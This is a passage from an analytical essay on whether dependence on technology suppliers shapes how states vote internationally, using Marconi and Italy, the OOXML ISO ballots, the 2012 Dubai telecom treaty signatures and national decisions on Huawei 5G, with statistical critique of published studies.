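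The timing supports the view that the contract had held Italy back, because the government's position changed once the contract did. It doesn't quite prove this, because by 1911 Marconi had largely given up the policy of refusing exchange, so Italy no longer had to choose between its supplier and the other governments. The concession followed years of Italian requests, which suggests that a valuable customer could influence its supplier too. Balbi describes Italy as one of the company's most important clients, and in 1906 Hall had written that the company's future growth might centre on the Italian navy.

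### How far one customer can be a guide

Few later cases offer evidence this direct. Italy signed its contract before the first conference, the rule threatened one company's business model, and the treaty shows which governments accepted it. Italy also said it preferred the other side's proposal but did not sign, citing the contract. Diplomats may feign such regret, but Italy's private request to Marconi in September 1903 suggests that its regret was at least partly sincere.

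The numbers are much weaker evidence. If six of the 27 states had stayed out at random, Britain and Italy would both have been among them about 4 per cent of the time. But Britain had its own firm to defend. Without it, five of 26 states stayed out, so a state picked at random would have been one of them about 19 per cent of the time. The signatures alone can't show whether Italy stayed out because of its contract or by chance, so the case depends on the letters and declarations behind them.

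Italy was also an unusual customer. Marconi was a national hero there, and Balbi reports that deputies debating the 1903 station did not want to impose technical conditions on him. The Italian navy already preferred to deal with a single supplier, as it had with undersea cables. Either attitude could have led Italy both to sign the contract and to defend the company in Berlin, which would make it a confounder. These attitudes explain Italy's arguments in 1903 quite well, but they explain less about 1906, when Italy accepted the principle of exchange and still withheld its signature.

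Other countries had bought from Marconi without accepting exclusive terms. Solari told the 1903 conference that he had seen Marconi sets on the ships of two large German lines, and that French and American warships carried them too. Yet all three countries led the campaign against the company. They had other suppliers, and the American navy could have replaced its Marconi sets with any of several systems it already used. The case is therefore good evidence that an exclusive contract can determine a government's position, but poor evidence that ordinary purchases do. A government buying network equipment today rarely signs a contract that a new international rule would force it to break, although some trade agreements commit states to positions on digital rules.

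## The ISO ballots on Microsoft's document format, 2007 and 2008

In 2007 and 2008, national standards bodies voted on whether to make Microsoft's newest document format an international standard. Governments used Word and Excel because almost every office did, and they had years of files in Microsoft's formats, but they had not signed a contract like Italy's with Marconi. The ballots therefore show how ordinary customers behave when their supplier has a clear stake in the result.

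### A second standard for the same job

Office Open XML (OOXML) is a set of file formats for text documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Microsoft developed it and passed it to Ecma International, an industry association, which published it as a standard in December 2006. Ecma then submitted the specification, about 6,000 pages long, to the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology. The submission followed a fast-track procedure, in which national bodies vote on a text that industry has already finished.

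ISO had already published a standard for office documents, the OpenDocument Format (ODF), in 2006. Many public bodies prefer ISO formats because they fear losing access to their own archives or having to pay for it, according to Mail & Guardian's *SA joins ISO dissent over Microsoft decision* (2008). ISO approval would therefore help Microsoft answer critics who wanted governments to stop using proprietary formats, as the software analyst Helm (2007) noted in *Office XML Loses Initial ISO Vote*.

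ODF's main backers included IBM and Sun Microsystems, which were also American. The American national body approved OOXML in both ballots, so a yes vote counts as alignment with the United States. But a no vote helped some American firms and hurt another, so it is weak evidence of hostility to the supplier state.

### Failure, then approval

ISO's two thresholds applied to both ballots. Electronic Frontier Finland (2008), a digital-rights association, compiled the counts.

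| | Required | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-members in favour | At least 66.7% | 17 of 32 (53%) | 24 of 32 (75%) |
| Negative votes among all national bodies | At most 25% | 18 of 69 (26%) | 10 of 71 (14%) |

Between the ballots, delegates met for five days in Geneva to address the objections. ISO (2008) attributed the new result to the changes they agreed there. South Africa complained in a formal appeal that the meeting had discussed only 67 of Ecma's 1,027 proposed responses. In a memo reproduced in Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals* (2008), the heads of ISO and IEC replied that the delegations had voted 29 to none to approve the procedure for voting on the rest.

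Nine of the 18 opponents switched to approval and one to abstention. Seven countries that had abstained also moved to approval. Only Cuba and Venezuela went from approval to disapproval.

### Eleven late arrivals

Shortly before the first ballot closed, 11 countries became P-members, whose votes count towards the two-thirds threshold. Electronic Frontier Finland (2007) found that nine of them approved the draft, while Ecuador opposed it and Trinidad and Tobago abstained. Among the older P-members, eight voted in favour and 14 against. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance (*p* = 0.0073).

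Many of the newcomers seem to have cared about only one ballot. Moody, in *Microsoft, OOXML and the ISO*, quotes the head of an ISO working group complaining that about two-thirds of the new members ignored later ballots and so delayed unrelated standards. Moody thought Microsoft had probably encouraged countries to join, but had no proof.

However, the newcomers did not decide either result. The draft failed in 2007 despite their support. In 2008 Ecuador and Venezuela voted no, so at most nine of the 11 could have voted yes. Excluding all 11, at least 71 per cent of P-member votes were still in favour. Joining late was not a reliable sign of loyalty either, since Venezuela later appealed against the approval.

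### Committees full of partners

Firms can sit on the committees that decide national votes. In Sweden, more than 20 companies joined the national standards institute, SIS, in the days before its August 2007 meeting, according to The Local's *Microsoft accused of buying Swedish votes* (2007). The committee then backed OOXML by 25 votes to 6, with 3 abstentions (The Register, *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote*, 2007). IDM's *Controversy Mars Swedish OOXML Vote* counted 23 newcomers and described them all as Microsoft certified partners that voted yes. If that is right, only two existing members voted for OOXML and six voted against it.

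A Microsoft employee had also e-mailed two partners asking them to take part. The e-mail mentioned marketing activities and extra support. Microsoft's standards director wrote in *Open XML*, a blog post from that week, that the employee had told both partners within hours to disregard the message, and that the message had not affected the vote. He also wrote that IBM had urged many of the same partners to join and vote no, and that Google had joined late too. Some of the newcomers may therefore not have been on Microsoft's side.

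SIS annulled the vote because one participant appeared to have voted more than once, and it said it would abstain in the international ballot. It gave no other reason for the annulment, according to The Register's *SIS nixes OOXML approval* (2007).

Moody collected similar reports from other countries. Italy's committee grew from 5 members to 83 voters, and a large majority of those who favoured unreserved approval were Microsoft's business partners. In Denmark, an anonymous Microsoft partner told a magazine that not submitting a favourable comment would have harmed the partner's relationship with the company and put sales leads, support and seminars at risk. Microsoft's local strategy manager denied telling partners what to think.

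The Danish account resembles Hirschman's theory of trade dependence, but applied to a firm. A reseller that depends on Microsoft's products for its income has far more to lose from displeasing the company than a government does. If enough resellers sit on the national committee, their dependence can determine the country's vote. Other suppliers can also exert influence through committee members. Microsoft and its allies accused IBM of improper influence through employees who sat on national bodies, according to The Financial Express' *Microsoft Open XML standards vote foments politics, dismay*.

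Venezuela argued in its appeal that large multinationals on either side could dominate the debate, and South Africa complained of "block-voting". The heads of ISO and IEC answered that the process had followed the rules and that national bodies should judge everything else by voting. But voting is no remedy if the supplier's partners control the votes. One critic quoted in EDRi's *Reactions on the ISO voting procedures* (2007) pointed out that ISO enforced no standard for how national bodies reached their decisions.

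### What the corruption statistics measure

Reports like these led Electronic Frontier Finland to test whether more corrupt countries were more likely to support OOXML in 2007. It split 70 member countries of the joint committee into two groups at the median of Transparency International's 2006 index of perceived corruption.

| | Approved | Disapproved | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| More corrupt half | 23 | 7 | 5 |
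| Less corrupt half | 13 | 11 | 11 |

Excluding abstentions, 77 per cent of the more corrupt countries approved, compared with 54 per cent of the less corrupt ones. The association used Fisher's exact test to calculate how often chance alone would give the more corrupt group at least 23 approvals, with the totals fixed at 36 approvals and 18 disapprovals. The result was about 7 times in 100 (one-tailed *p* = 0.073), above the usual significance threshold of 5 in 100.

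The association later reported a stronger result, *p* = 0.019, from a test that uses each country's exact corruption score. It chose this test after seeing the first result, and it also added 17 countries from outside the committee, most of which had poor scores and none of which had voted no. For the 2008 ballot, the association found no significant link between corruption and votes. Corruption levels can hardly have changed much in the seven months between ballots, so the 2007 pattern probably depended on something specific to that ballot.

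Even a robust link between the index and the votes would not show that dependence on Microsoft influenced them, because the index measures perceived corruption. Corruption tends to go with poverty, and a poor country's standards body may have nobody with time to read a 6,000-page draft. It may then approve the draft by default, or because the only people who offered advice worked for the supplier.

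The corruption index could stand in for dependence on Microsoft only if countries with more corruption relied more on its software, and usage figures don't suggest that they did. Spriestersbach's *International OpenOffice market shares in 2010* identified office software by the fonts installed on website visitors' computers. It found Microsoft Office on 88 per cent of computers in both India and the Netherlands, and on 68 per cent in both China and Sweden. Corruption scores differ widely within each pair.

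In these figures, countries that used Microsoft Office more were no more likely to support Microsoft. Nine countries in the survey, not counting the United States, approved OOXML in 2007, and Office was on an average of 77 per cent of their machines. In seven that disapproved, the average was 79 per cent. This is weak evidence, because the survey came more than two years after the ballot, drew its visitors mainly from German websites and had a margin of error of up to 15 points. Microsoft was also so dominant everywhere that dependence varied little between countries.

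### Four large customers that voted no

Brazil, India, China and South Africa opposed OOXML in both ballots. The survey found Microsoft Office on 85 per cent of Brazilian machines, 88 per cent of Indian ones and 68 per cent of Chinese ones. It has no figure for South Africa. However, the Danish Competition Authority's *The market for office software* (2009) put Microsoft's share in Denmark at 90 per cent or more and found that the market was international, so Microsoft's share was probably high in South Africa too.

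These customers would have found it hard to leave Microsoft. Consultants working for the Danish authority said that organisations changing software must redevelop their templates and macros (small automated routines). But a no vote did not require anyone to change software. If ISO had rejected OOXML, every installed copy of Word would have kept working, and Microsoft could hardly have withdrawn its products from Brazil or India without giving up very large markets. Dependence therefore gave Microsoft little leverage over these governments.

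Some of these countries already wanted alternatives. According to the Danish authority, Brazil made ODF mandatory for new central-government systems in 2006, and South Africa required agencies to use ODF or one of two plain-text formats from 2007. India had decided to use ODF without excluding other formats. China had made no decision, so an ODF policy cannot explain its vote. Much of this information came from the ODF Alliance, which promoted the format. Microsoft told the authority that Brazilian and South African agencies could still use other formats and that South Africa had given its policy low priority.

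Cost was one motive for seeking alternatives. South Africa's minister for public service, Geraldine Fraser-Moleketi, said the price of technology was "astronomically high" because it was developed in the West and sold in volatile foreign currencies, according to Linux Today's *Africa Should Use Open Source, Says Minister*. In Brazil and South Africa, at least, dependence on technology suppliers seems to have made governments want alternatives.

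A yes vote does not prove loyalty to Microsoft, because a country that wanted to depend less on the company could also have reason to approve its format. Rivals can more easily build software that opens Microsoft's files if the format is public, and the Danish authority expected the new format to help competitors this way. Blind (2008), in *A Welfare Analysis of Standards Competition*, also argued for keeping both standards, provided that other firms could obtain the rights and technical information they needed. When it is unclear which technology is better, choosing one too early risks locking everyone into the worse one.

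### The opponents that changed sides

Alliances fit the changes in votes between the two ballots better than market shares do. Ten of the 18 countries that voted no in 2007 were NATO members or American treaty allies in Asia: Britain, Canada, the Czech Republic, Denmark, France, Norway, Japan, South Korea, the Philippines and Thailand. By March 2008, all of them except Canada had stopped voting no. Of the other eight, only Ireland had stopped. If the ten countries that stopped had been chosen at random from the 18, a split at least this uneven would occur about twice in a thousand draws.

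This does not show that Washington asked its allies for anything. The pattern was identified only after the results were known, so the calculation is less impressive than it sounds, and New Zealand, a former full ally, stayed opposed. Many of the allies also had large software industries, and therefore many local firms with ties to Microsoft. Loyalty to the United States also doesn't explain why ten allies initially voted no. Ideology may explain part of the remaining opposition, since the governments of Cuba, Iran, Venezuela and Ecuador were at odds with the United States.

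### The protest from Brasília

The national bodies of Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the approval. None of the appeals won the two-thirds support it needed on the ISO and IEC management boards, according to the announcement reproduced in *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals* (2008). At the end of August 2008, officials from the state IT organisations of Brazil, Cuba, Ecuador, Paraguay, South Africa and Venezuela signed a protest at CONSEGI, a conference on free software in Brasília.

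Updegrove's *The CONSEGI 2008 Declaration* (2008) gives the full text. The signatories objected to what they called the bending of the rules and to the overlap with ODF, in which they had already invested. In Brazil, translating the ODF standard into Portuguese had taken over a year. The signatories said governments should no longer automatically consider an ISO/IEC standard for official use.

The declaration is better evidence of what these agencies wanted than of how their countries had voted. Paraguay had cast no ballot, and India had appealed but did not sign. Ecuador's signatory was the presidency's director of free software, whose job was to promote alternatives to products like Microsoft's. The signatories wrote that they would not "waste any more resources on lobbying our national bodies", which shows that even state agencies had to lobby for their country's vote.

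Microsoft later made it easier to follow an ODF policy without changing supplier. By August 2009, Office 2007 was the only office suite that could edit and save documents in both formats, according to the Danish Competition Authority.

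## The 2012 vote on the telecommunications treaty in Dubai

The World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT-12) met in Dubai from 3 to 14 December 2012. Governments decided for themselves, and no company's product was on the agenda. In the ISO ballots, by contrast, Microsoft had a product at stake and its partners sat on some of the voting committees. China and the United States took opposite sides in Dubai, so whether a country signed the resulting treaty can be compared with its dependence on either of them. The political scientist Rachel Hulvey has made that comparison for most of the states that attended.

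### A telephone treaty and the internet

The conference revised the 1988 International Telecommunication Regulations, which ITU describes as the binding treaty that helps networks in different countries connect and work together. The regulations also set out how telephone companies can share the revenue from international calls. Member states submitted 1,275 proposals, according to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai*, and many were uncontroversial. Under the new text, states should promote clear information about roaming prices, better access for people with disabilities and less electronic waste. An attached resolution deals with the difficulty landlocked and small island states have in reaching international fibre cables.

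Delegates disagreed about whether the treaty should also cover the internet, which hardly anyone outside universities and laboratories had used in 1988. Engineers, companies and non-profit bodies such as the IETF and ICANN had since come to run most of it, and governments had at most an advisory role. BusinessTech's *Global telecom treaty signed by 89 nations* reports that a bloc led by the United States wanted governments to leave the internet alone, while Russia, China and much of Africa and the Middle East wanted more government oversight.

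*Cyber Sovereignty* (Hulvey 2022) uses the ITU's archives to trace the arguments. China proposed an article on each state's "responsibility and right" to protect the security of networks on its territory, and wanted states to supervise the companies that ran them. China and a group of Arab states also wanted measures against spam. The United States replied that the existing organisations could respond faster, and pointed to the growth of firms like Google and Cisco. American officials warned that an intergovernmental body could end up helping governments censor. Google campaigned against any role for the ITU, which it said could put "government handcuffs on the Net".

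American suppliers therefore thought they had something to lose, but the final text contained little that would have cost them money. Some states had wanted detailed treaty provisions on the exchange of international traffic. One delegation objected that these could distort the market, and the conference replaced them with a resolution calling for further study. The treaty also had no rules on whose equipment a network could use, so Huawei and ZTE had no direct stake in it. If countries that bought from the two companies signed because they depended on them, they were probably trying to please the Chinese government.

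### How consensus broke down

By the last two days, delegates had settled several of the hardest questions. They agreed on weaker articles about security and spam after adding a statement that the regulations "do not address the content-related aspects of telecommunications". But they could not agree on the preamble.

The United States had proposed that states carry out the treaty in line with their human rights obligations. China objected that this gave states duties without rights, and listed several rights that states should have, including sovereignty and development. The African Group then proposed that the treaty recognise every member state's right of access to international networks. Sweden, Britain, Switzerland and Denmark objected, mostly on the ground that human rights belong to individuals. The chairman put a shortened version of the African text to a vote, and it passed 77 to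 33.

Hulvey attributes this result to the appeal of China's language about sovereignty. But the clause also concerned dependence. Botswana's delegate argued that a state cannot offer education, commerce or health services online without access to the international infrastructure that carries them. Cuba and Iran, which spoke up for the rights of states, were under American sanctions that restricted what American firms could sell them. A right of access would have given such countries an argument against being cut off. Dependence on American technology may therefore have been a reason to vote against the United States.

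The American delegation then announced that it could not support a treaty "inconsistent with the multi-stakeholder model of Internet governance". In that model, companies, engineers and civic groups share decisions with governments. LIRNEasia's *Who signed ITRs and who did not* (2012) lists 12 states that then warned that they would not be able to sign. Ten did not sign, but Egypt and Qatar did.

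### What a signature meant

There is no list of how each state voted on the preamble, so studies of "the vote" in Dubai usually analyse the signatures of 14 December. ITU lists 89 signatories, and 55 states did not sign. Another seven states attended the conference but appear in neither total. The 55 did not all reject the treaty. Khalil (2012) reported that the chairman urged states that did not want to sign, or that needed to hold consultations, to think again.

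Some of the signatures committed governments to very little. ITU's *Final Acts of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013) shows that Mexico and Uruguay signed subject to later approval. Thailand declared that it had not consented to be bound and would not apply the new rules provisionally. The United Arab Emirates, which hosted the conference, declared that it would not be bound until it notified the ITU of its consent. Kenya filed a reservation containing the words "in signing the Final Acts" but is not among the signatories. Its delegates may have been preparing for either outcome or copied the usual wording.

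The treaty was also milder than the rhetoric on either side. Its articles do not mention the internet, although one of the five attached resolutions is about the internet's growth. States must "endeavour to ensure" that their networks are secure, and they "should endeavour" to limit spam. References to ITU standards do not make those standards binding. The treaty omits China's proposal that states should supervise companies. The ITU announced that the text asserted everyone's right to freedom of expression, but the articles do not mention this right, and the preamble contains only a general commitment to human rights.

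Refusing to sign had little practical consequence. Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT* pointed out that the conference had in effect left two treaties in place, the 2012 text for countries that accepted it and the 1988 text for everyone else. The new version would not take effect until 2015. According to the same article, even some opponents, including the head of the American delegation, conceded that its likely consequences differed greatly from its possible ones.

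A signature therefore may not have been a vote for China's view of the internet. A government could have signed because it wanted better roaming rules or cheaper access to cables. Twenty of the 89 signatories were landlocked developing countries, including Botswana, Nepal, Paraguay and Uganda, and the cable resolution probably appealed to them. But Armenia, Malawi, Moldova and Mongolia, which are also landlocked, did not sign.

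### Hulvey's test

Hulvey used logistic regression, a method for analyzing yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how each of several factors changed the odds that a state signed, holding the others constant. Four of the factors measured ties that a great power could exploit or benefits it could offer.

| Measure | What it was meant to capture | Link with signing |
|---|---|---|
| Exports to China relative to GDP | China's ability to threaten a loss of trade | None found |
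| Number of Chinese digital projects | Benefits of Chinese technology | Some evidence of a positive link |
| Defence cooperation agreements with the US | Washington's ability to withdraw security help | Little or none |
| Government requests to Google for user data | Reliance on American technology firms | None found |
| Distance from the US in UN voting | Preference for a strong state role | Positive |
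| Membership of the G77 | Belonging to the developing countries' bloc | Positive |
| Share of the population online | Level of digital development | Negative |
| GDP per head | Need for the ITU's help | Positive |

The count of digital projects covers the Digital Silk Road, China's programme of technology projects abroad. The count includes telecom networks, undersea cables, surveillance and "smart city" systems, training and 5G. Hulvey took the records from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. The distance in UN voting is based on the ideal points of Bailey and colleagues. The G77, or Group of 77, is the main coalition of developing countries at the UN.

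Hulvey also found no clear link between signing and the skills and resources of a country's internet regulators, its exposure to foreign misinformation, or its experience in earlier UN talks on cybersecurity. Higher income, measured by GDP, was associated with signing when the other factors were held constant. This was a surprise, because poorer countries should have been more likely to sign if governments had signed to get technical help from the ITU.

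States more distant from the United States were much more likely to sign. With the other factors at their averages, a state as far from the United States as Azerbaijan had a 99 per cent predicted probability of signing, and a G77 member had a 97 per cent probability. The probability for a state like Denmark was lower, but how much lower is unclear because the paper gives the figure both as 0.5 and as five per cent, with a margin of error from zero to 63 per cent.

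Hulvey divided states into thirds by how much their UN votes differed from those of the United States, and called the groups liberal, independent and statist.

| Group | Signed | Did not sign | Share that signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statist | 47 | 2 | 96% |
| Independent | 35 | 9 | 80% |
| Liberal | 7 | 42 | 14% |

These figures include all 89 signatories but only 53 of the 55 states that did not sign. Predicting that every statist and independent state would sign and every liberal one would refuse is correct for 124 of the 142 states, or 87 per cent. Predicting that every state would sign is correct for 63 per cent. If dependence had an effect separate from general political alignment, it should be easiest to see in the 18 states that the first prediction gets wrong.

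### How well the test measures dependence

Hulvey concludes that the results are strong evidence against the idea that great powers win such contests by exploiting other countries' dependence on them. The measures are too indirect to support such a strong conclusion, at least about technology suppliers.

Exports to China measure how much a country depends on China as a customer. A country that sells most of its copper to China has reason to fear losing that market, but it may own no Chinese network equipment. Strüver's study of UN votes found that imports from China predicted close alignment with China while exports to China did not, so Hulvey may have left out the more relevant measure, imports.

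The number of requests to Google is also a poor measure of dependence on American technology. Police and other authorities send these requests to get evidence from user accounts, and how often they do so depends on a country's size, its laws and how its investigators work. A country could rely on Google for search, e-mail and phone software and still send few requests. Most countries outside China used American internet services heavily in 2012, so this shared dependence cannot explain why they voted differently, just as the widespread use of Microsoft Office cannot explain the split in the ISO ballots.

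Of the dependence measures, the count of Chinese projects comes closest to measuring dependence on suppliers, and it is the only one associated with signing. But Hulvey compiled it years after the conference. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, assessed the Digital Silk Road in October 2025, "a decade after its inception", so it began around 2015, and no country had a commercial 5G network in 2012. Chinese firms had been selling equipment abroad for years by 2012, so some of the projects may predate the conference, but the count also includes projects that came after countries signed.

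Reverse causation is therefore a serious possibility. China may have offered more projects to governments that had supported it in Dubai, or those governments may have been more willing to accept them. The count also gives a short training course the same weight as a national phone network. A better test would use only contracts from before December 2012 and estimate what each would have cost to replace.

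Defence agreements are a similarly rough measure of military reliance. Alliances seem to have mattered more than Hulvey's result implies, because Turkey was the only NATO member that signed. But NATO members also tend to vote with the United States at the UN. Since the model already holds UN voting constant, its estimate for defence ties includes only their effect beyond this general alignment. The same is true of supplier dependence, which may itself have influenced how a government votes at the UN.

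### What the ideology result shows

The strongest predictor is also flawed, because it measures how far a state's UN votes were from American ones, not what its government thought about the internet. As a result, Hulvey's liberal group includes Russia, which was among the leading advocates of state control at the conference. Turkey, Ukraine and South Sudan, which also signed, are oddly counted as liberal too. Hulvey's second measure of ideology, an index of liberal democracy that reflects civil liberties and limits on government, is closer to the idea of statism.

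The regression shows that states that usually voted differently from the United States at the UN also tended to sign a treaty that the United States opposed. UN voting records therefore predict most of the signatures without any information about who supplied a country's technology. But the regression doesn't explain why these states differ from the United States.

The vote also cannot show that China's talk of sovereignty persuaded anyone. Every delegation heard both the Chinese and the American arguments, so there is no comparison group that heard only one. Governments that already distrusted American influence might have signed the treaty regardless of what China said.

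Regional blocs weaken the evidence further. By the ITU's regional grouping, 38 of the signatories were African, 26 came from Asia, the Middle East and the Pacific, and 18 from the Americas. Six came from eastern Europe and northern Asia, and only one, Turkey, from western Europe. None of the 27 members of the European Union signed, and the European Parliament had passed a resolution before the conference opposing a larger role for the ITU. If governments in a region settled their positions together, the regression will look more certain than it should.

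### The states in the middle

Hulvey's idea of an independent group draws on *Tipping the Scale*, a 2014 study by Maurer and Morgus of "global swing states" in internet governance. Researchers have no agreed way to identify such states, but they usually begin by excluding governments that belong firmly to one camp, such as European Union members. In Dubai, the independent states decided which side had the majority. If the 35 that signed had all refused, the treaty would have had 54 signatures, and 88 states would have stayed out.

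Some of the best evidence comes from states that did not act as their alliances or blocs would suggest. South Korea signed even though it relied on American troops for its defence. Dependence on China's network suppliers is an unlikely reason, because South Korea had its own large equipment maker, Samsung. The country was due to host the ITU's next plenipotentiary conference, in Busan in 2014, and may not have wanted to reject the organisation's treaty beforehand. None of the variables in the regression would capture a motive like this.

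Saudi Arabia also signed the treaty, even though, as Hulvey notes, it relied heavily on the United States for military help and intelligence. It had called for a larger government role, and its close security ties to Washington did not stop it from acting on that preference. Armenia, a partial counterpart on the Russian side, hosted a Russian military base and joined Russia and four other former Soviet states in a declaration at the end of the conference, but it was the only one of the six that did not sign the treaty.

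According to the model, G77 membership made India, Kenya and Chile very likely to sign, but none of them did. Colombia, Costa Rica, Malawi and Mongolia, also G77 members, did not sign either. Kenya and Costa Rica had warned that they might not sign. For the others, the missing signature alone doesn't show whether the government objected to the treaty or wanted more time.

India is particularly relevant because it is one of the five countries with the most Chinese digital investment in a later version of Hulvey's data, which adjusts for the share of citizens online. Of the other four, Burundi and Uganda signed in Dubai. Eritrea and Pakistan are neither among the signatories nor among the states that filed declarations, so they may not have taken part. CNAS chose Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia as its case studies of the Digital Silk Road, and all of these except Kenya signed. These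 groups are very small, and most of the investment probably came later, but they give little reason to think that China's largest technology customers were unusually loyal.

### A second vote, with different results

In 2018 the UN General Assembly voted to create a working group on cybersecurity that every member state could join. Earlier talks had usually involved experts from only 15 to 25 countries. China backed the new group because it gave governments the main role, and many liberal states opposed it. In *Polarizing the United Nations*, Hulvey (2023) used many of the same measures to test which states voted in favour.

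She ran four models, each with a different measure of ideology. Chinese digital investment had a positive coefficient in all four, but none was statistically significant. The model that includes UN voting gives a coefficient of 0.917 with a standard error of 1.419. A country's investment score varied by a standard deviation of 0.35, so a typical difference in investment would multiply the odds of a yes vote by

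*e*^(0.35 × 0.917) ≈ 1.4

However, the standard error is so large that the 95 per cent confidence interval for this multiplier runs from about 0.5 to 3.7. Chinese investment could have halved the odds of a yes vote or more than tripled them, so the result is not good evidence that supplier dependence had no effect.

The estimate for UN voting is much clearer. By the same calculation, with a coefficient of 4.076, an increase of one standard deviation (0.80) in a state's distance from the United States in UN voting multiplies the odds of a yes vote by about 26. A state that was equally likely to vote either way would then have a 96 per cent chance of voting yes.

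Proximity to the planned routes of the Belt and Road Initiative did predict support in three of the four models, so China's general economic presence may have mattered more than its role as a technology supplier. This could also explain the Dubai result. Hulvey's earlier paper describes no separate measure of proximity to these routes, so its count of digital projects may have reflected the influence of Chinese investment as a whole.

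The result for requests to Google was also different this time. States that sent more requests were significantly less likely to support the working group. Hulvey now treated the requests as a sign of commitment to the liberal internet, although her earlier paper had used them to measure reliance on American firms. If they do measure reliance, the new result would be evidence that customers side with their supplier state. But the model with Google requests did not control for UN voting, so the states that sent more requests may simply have been politically closer to the United States.

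The effect of income also reversed. Richer countries were more likely to sign in Dubai, other things being equal, while poorer countries were more likely to vote for the working group. These were different questions in different years, so the results need not match, but it would be unwise to base a general theory on any of the smaller effects in either study.

### Reactions to China as a sponsor

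Hulvey then transcribed 1,622 government speeches from the working group and scored them by whether their vocabulary was closer to China's or to the European Union's. If China had been persuading liberal states, their speeches should have moved closer to China's over time. Instead, liberal and non-liberal states remained divided, and they moved further apart on new international law. South Korea had signed the treaty in Dubai, but it called a binding cybersecurity agreement "impractical and potentially misleading" at that stage.

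To find out why liberal states resisted, Hulvey ran an experiment with 212 diplomats recruited through LinkedIn advertisements. She classified 141 as officials of democracies and 71 as officials of authoritarian states. All read about a proposal for new international rules on information technology. One version named no sponsor, another named China, a third described the rules as strengthening sovereignty, and a fourth both named China and mentioned sovereignty. The diplomats then reported whether they would support the rules and encourage others to do so.

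Naming China in the proposal reduced support among democratic officials by 22.4 percentage points. Mentioning sovereignty without China reduced it by only about four points, which could easily have been chance, and mentioning both reduced it by 21.3 points. Authoritarian officials reacted little to China's name. Their support was about five points higher when the proposal mentioned both China and sovereignty, which could also have been chance.

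Adding sovereignty to China's proposal did not significantly increase support in either group, which weakens Hulvey's earlier explanation of the Dubai signatures. The results also suggest that a democratic government may resist a proposal because of who makes it. A Canadian official wrote that Canada would not support the rules "because they are presented by China". If many democratic middle powers react this way, any influence China gains by supplying their technology would have to overcome this reluctance.

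The experiment is a limited guide to real votes. With 71 authoritarian officials spread over four versions, each version had only about 18 of them, too few to detect a moderate effect. The study's stated cut-offs for democracy and authoritarian rule also leave a wide range of governments in between, probably including many swing states. And a diplomat answering a survey doesn't risk losing a loan or a supplier. Hulvey did not compare officials from countries that ran on Chinese equipment with officials from countries that did not, although a larger sample could have allowed this in the same experiment.

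## National decisions on Huawei in 5G networks

The Dubai signatures could not show whether governments side with their suppliers or choose suppliers from countries they already side with. Decisions about 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, offer a better test. From 2018 onwards, governments had to decide whether operators could buy 5G equipment from Huawei, which had supplied much of the world's 4G equipment. These were purchasing and security decisions, with no ballot or common text, but they followed years of recorded positions on other questions, so it is possible to check whether a government's alignment or its choice of supplier came first.

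### A purchase that both powers cared about

A mobile network has a core, which directs traffic and identifies users, and a radio access network of antennas and base stations. The supplier usually maintains the equipment for years after the sale, so it keeps some access to the network. *The “Huawei Saga” in Europe revisited* (Rühlig, 2025) describes fears that China could use this access to spy or to shut down part of the network in a conflict. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence work. Independent evaluators found poor software engineering in Huawei's products, but nobody has proved that Huawei deliberately built in back doors or that China exploited the flaws.

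The United States effectively kept Huawei out of its own 5G networks in May 2019. In August 2020 it launched the Clean Network, a programme whose members pledged to avoid Chinese 5G equipment. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, warned that countries using Huawei could lose access to American intelligence, and the United States has since put clauses about suppliers into some trade agreements. China also made threats. Its ambassador in Berlin said in December 2019 that there would be "consequences" if Germany excluded Huawei. A government therefore risked retaliation whichever way it decided, and its decision is some evidence of which threat it feared more.

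### Seventy countries on a four-point scale

Christie and colleagues studied 70 of the largest economies other than the United States and China. They used news reports to score each country's stance on Huawei's 5G equipment as of 15 October 2021. Eighteen countries scored 1, for full use without apparent restrictions, and 23 scored 2, for an open approach. Another 23 scored 3, because the government had imposed considerable restrictions or operators had avoided Huawei. Only Australia, Britain, Japan, Poland, Romania and Sweden scored 4, for a full ban.

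The researchers used ordered logistic regression, which suits outcomes that have an order but no fixed distance between levels. The method gives each country a hidden score and assumes the country moves up a level when this score passes a cut point. They ran three models: one with the country's economic size, military spending and distance from Beijing, another with its security ties to the United States, and the last with the shares of its trade with China and the United States.

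Security ties gave the most consistent results. The table shows the predicted probability of the two extreme stances at the lowest and highest values of each tie, with the other ties held at their averages.

| | Unrestricted use | Full ban |
|---|---|---|
| No alliance or partnership with the US | 41% | 2% |
| Alliance or partnership | 20% | 6% |
| Smallest US troop presence | 44% | 2% |
| Largest US troop presence | 5% | 25% |
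| No arms imports from the US | 31% | 4% |
| Largest US share of arms imports | 8% | 18% |

Countries with larger economies and military budgets also restricted Huawei more, while distance from Beijing made no clear difference. Countries that bought more of their imports from China were more open to Huawei, and this was the only statistically significant link among the six trade measures.

Christie and colleagues conclude that trade had only a very limited effect, but their own coefficient for Chinese imports, −0.082, is fairly large. If China's share of a country's imports were ten percentage points higher, the odds of a more restrictive score would be multiplied by

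*e*^(10 × −0.082) ≈ 0.44

The odds would fall by more than half. Strüver found the same pattern in UN votes, so the result for imports deserves more attention than it gets in the paper.

The study also doesn't include security ties and trade in the same model. Countries that import heavily from China may tend to be the ones without American bases, in which case separate models can't separate the effect of trade from that of security ties. The trade model covers only 52 of the 70 countries, which makes it even harder to compare with the security model.

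### Errors in the published results

An outcome with four levels has three cut points, but the results table prints five for each model. Five would fit a six-level version of the scale, which Christie and colleagues say they ran as a check. The log likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits the data, also suggests that the table describes the six-level version. A model that ignored every predictor and used only the shares of the four scores would have a log likelihood of

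18 ln(18/70) + 23 ln(23/70) + 23 ln(23/70) + 6 ln(6/70) ≈ −90.4

Adding predictors can only raise this number, but the table gives −106.7 for the model that covers all 70 countries. The predicted probabilities seem to come from yet another model, because they imply a gap of about 4.0 between the lowest and highest cut points, while the gap between the cut points printed for the security model is 3.6.

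Either the standard error for Chinese imports or the reported significance is also wrong. The coefficient is almost seven times the printed standard error of 0.012, which would make it significant far beyond the 1 per cent level, but it is reported as significant at 5 per cent in the table and at 10 per cent in the text.

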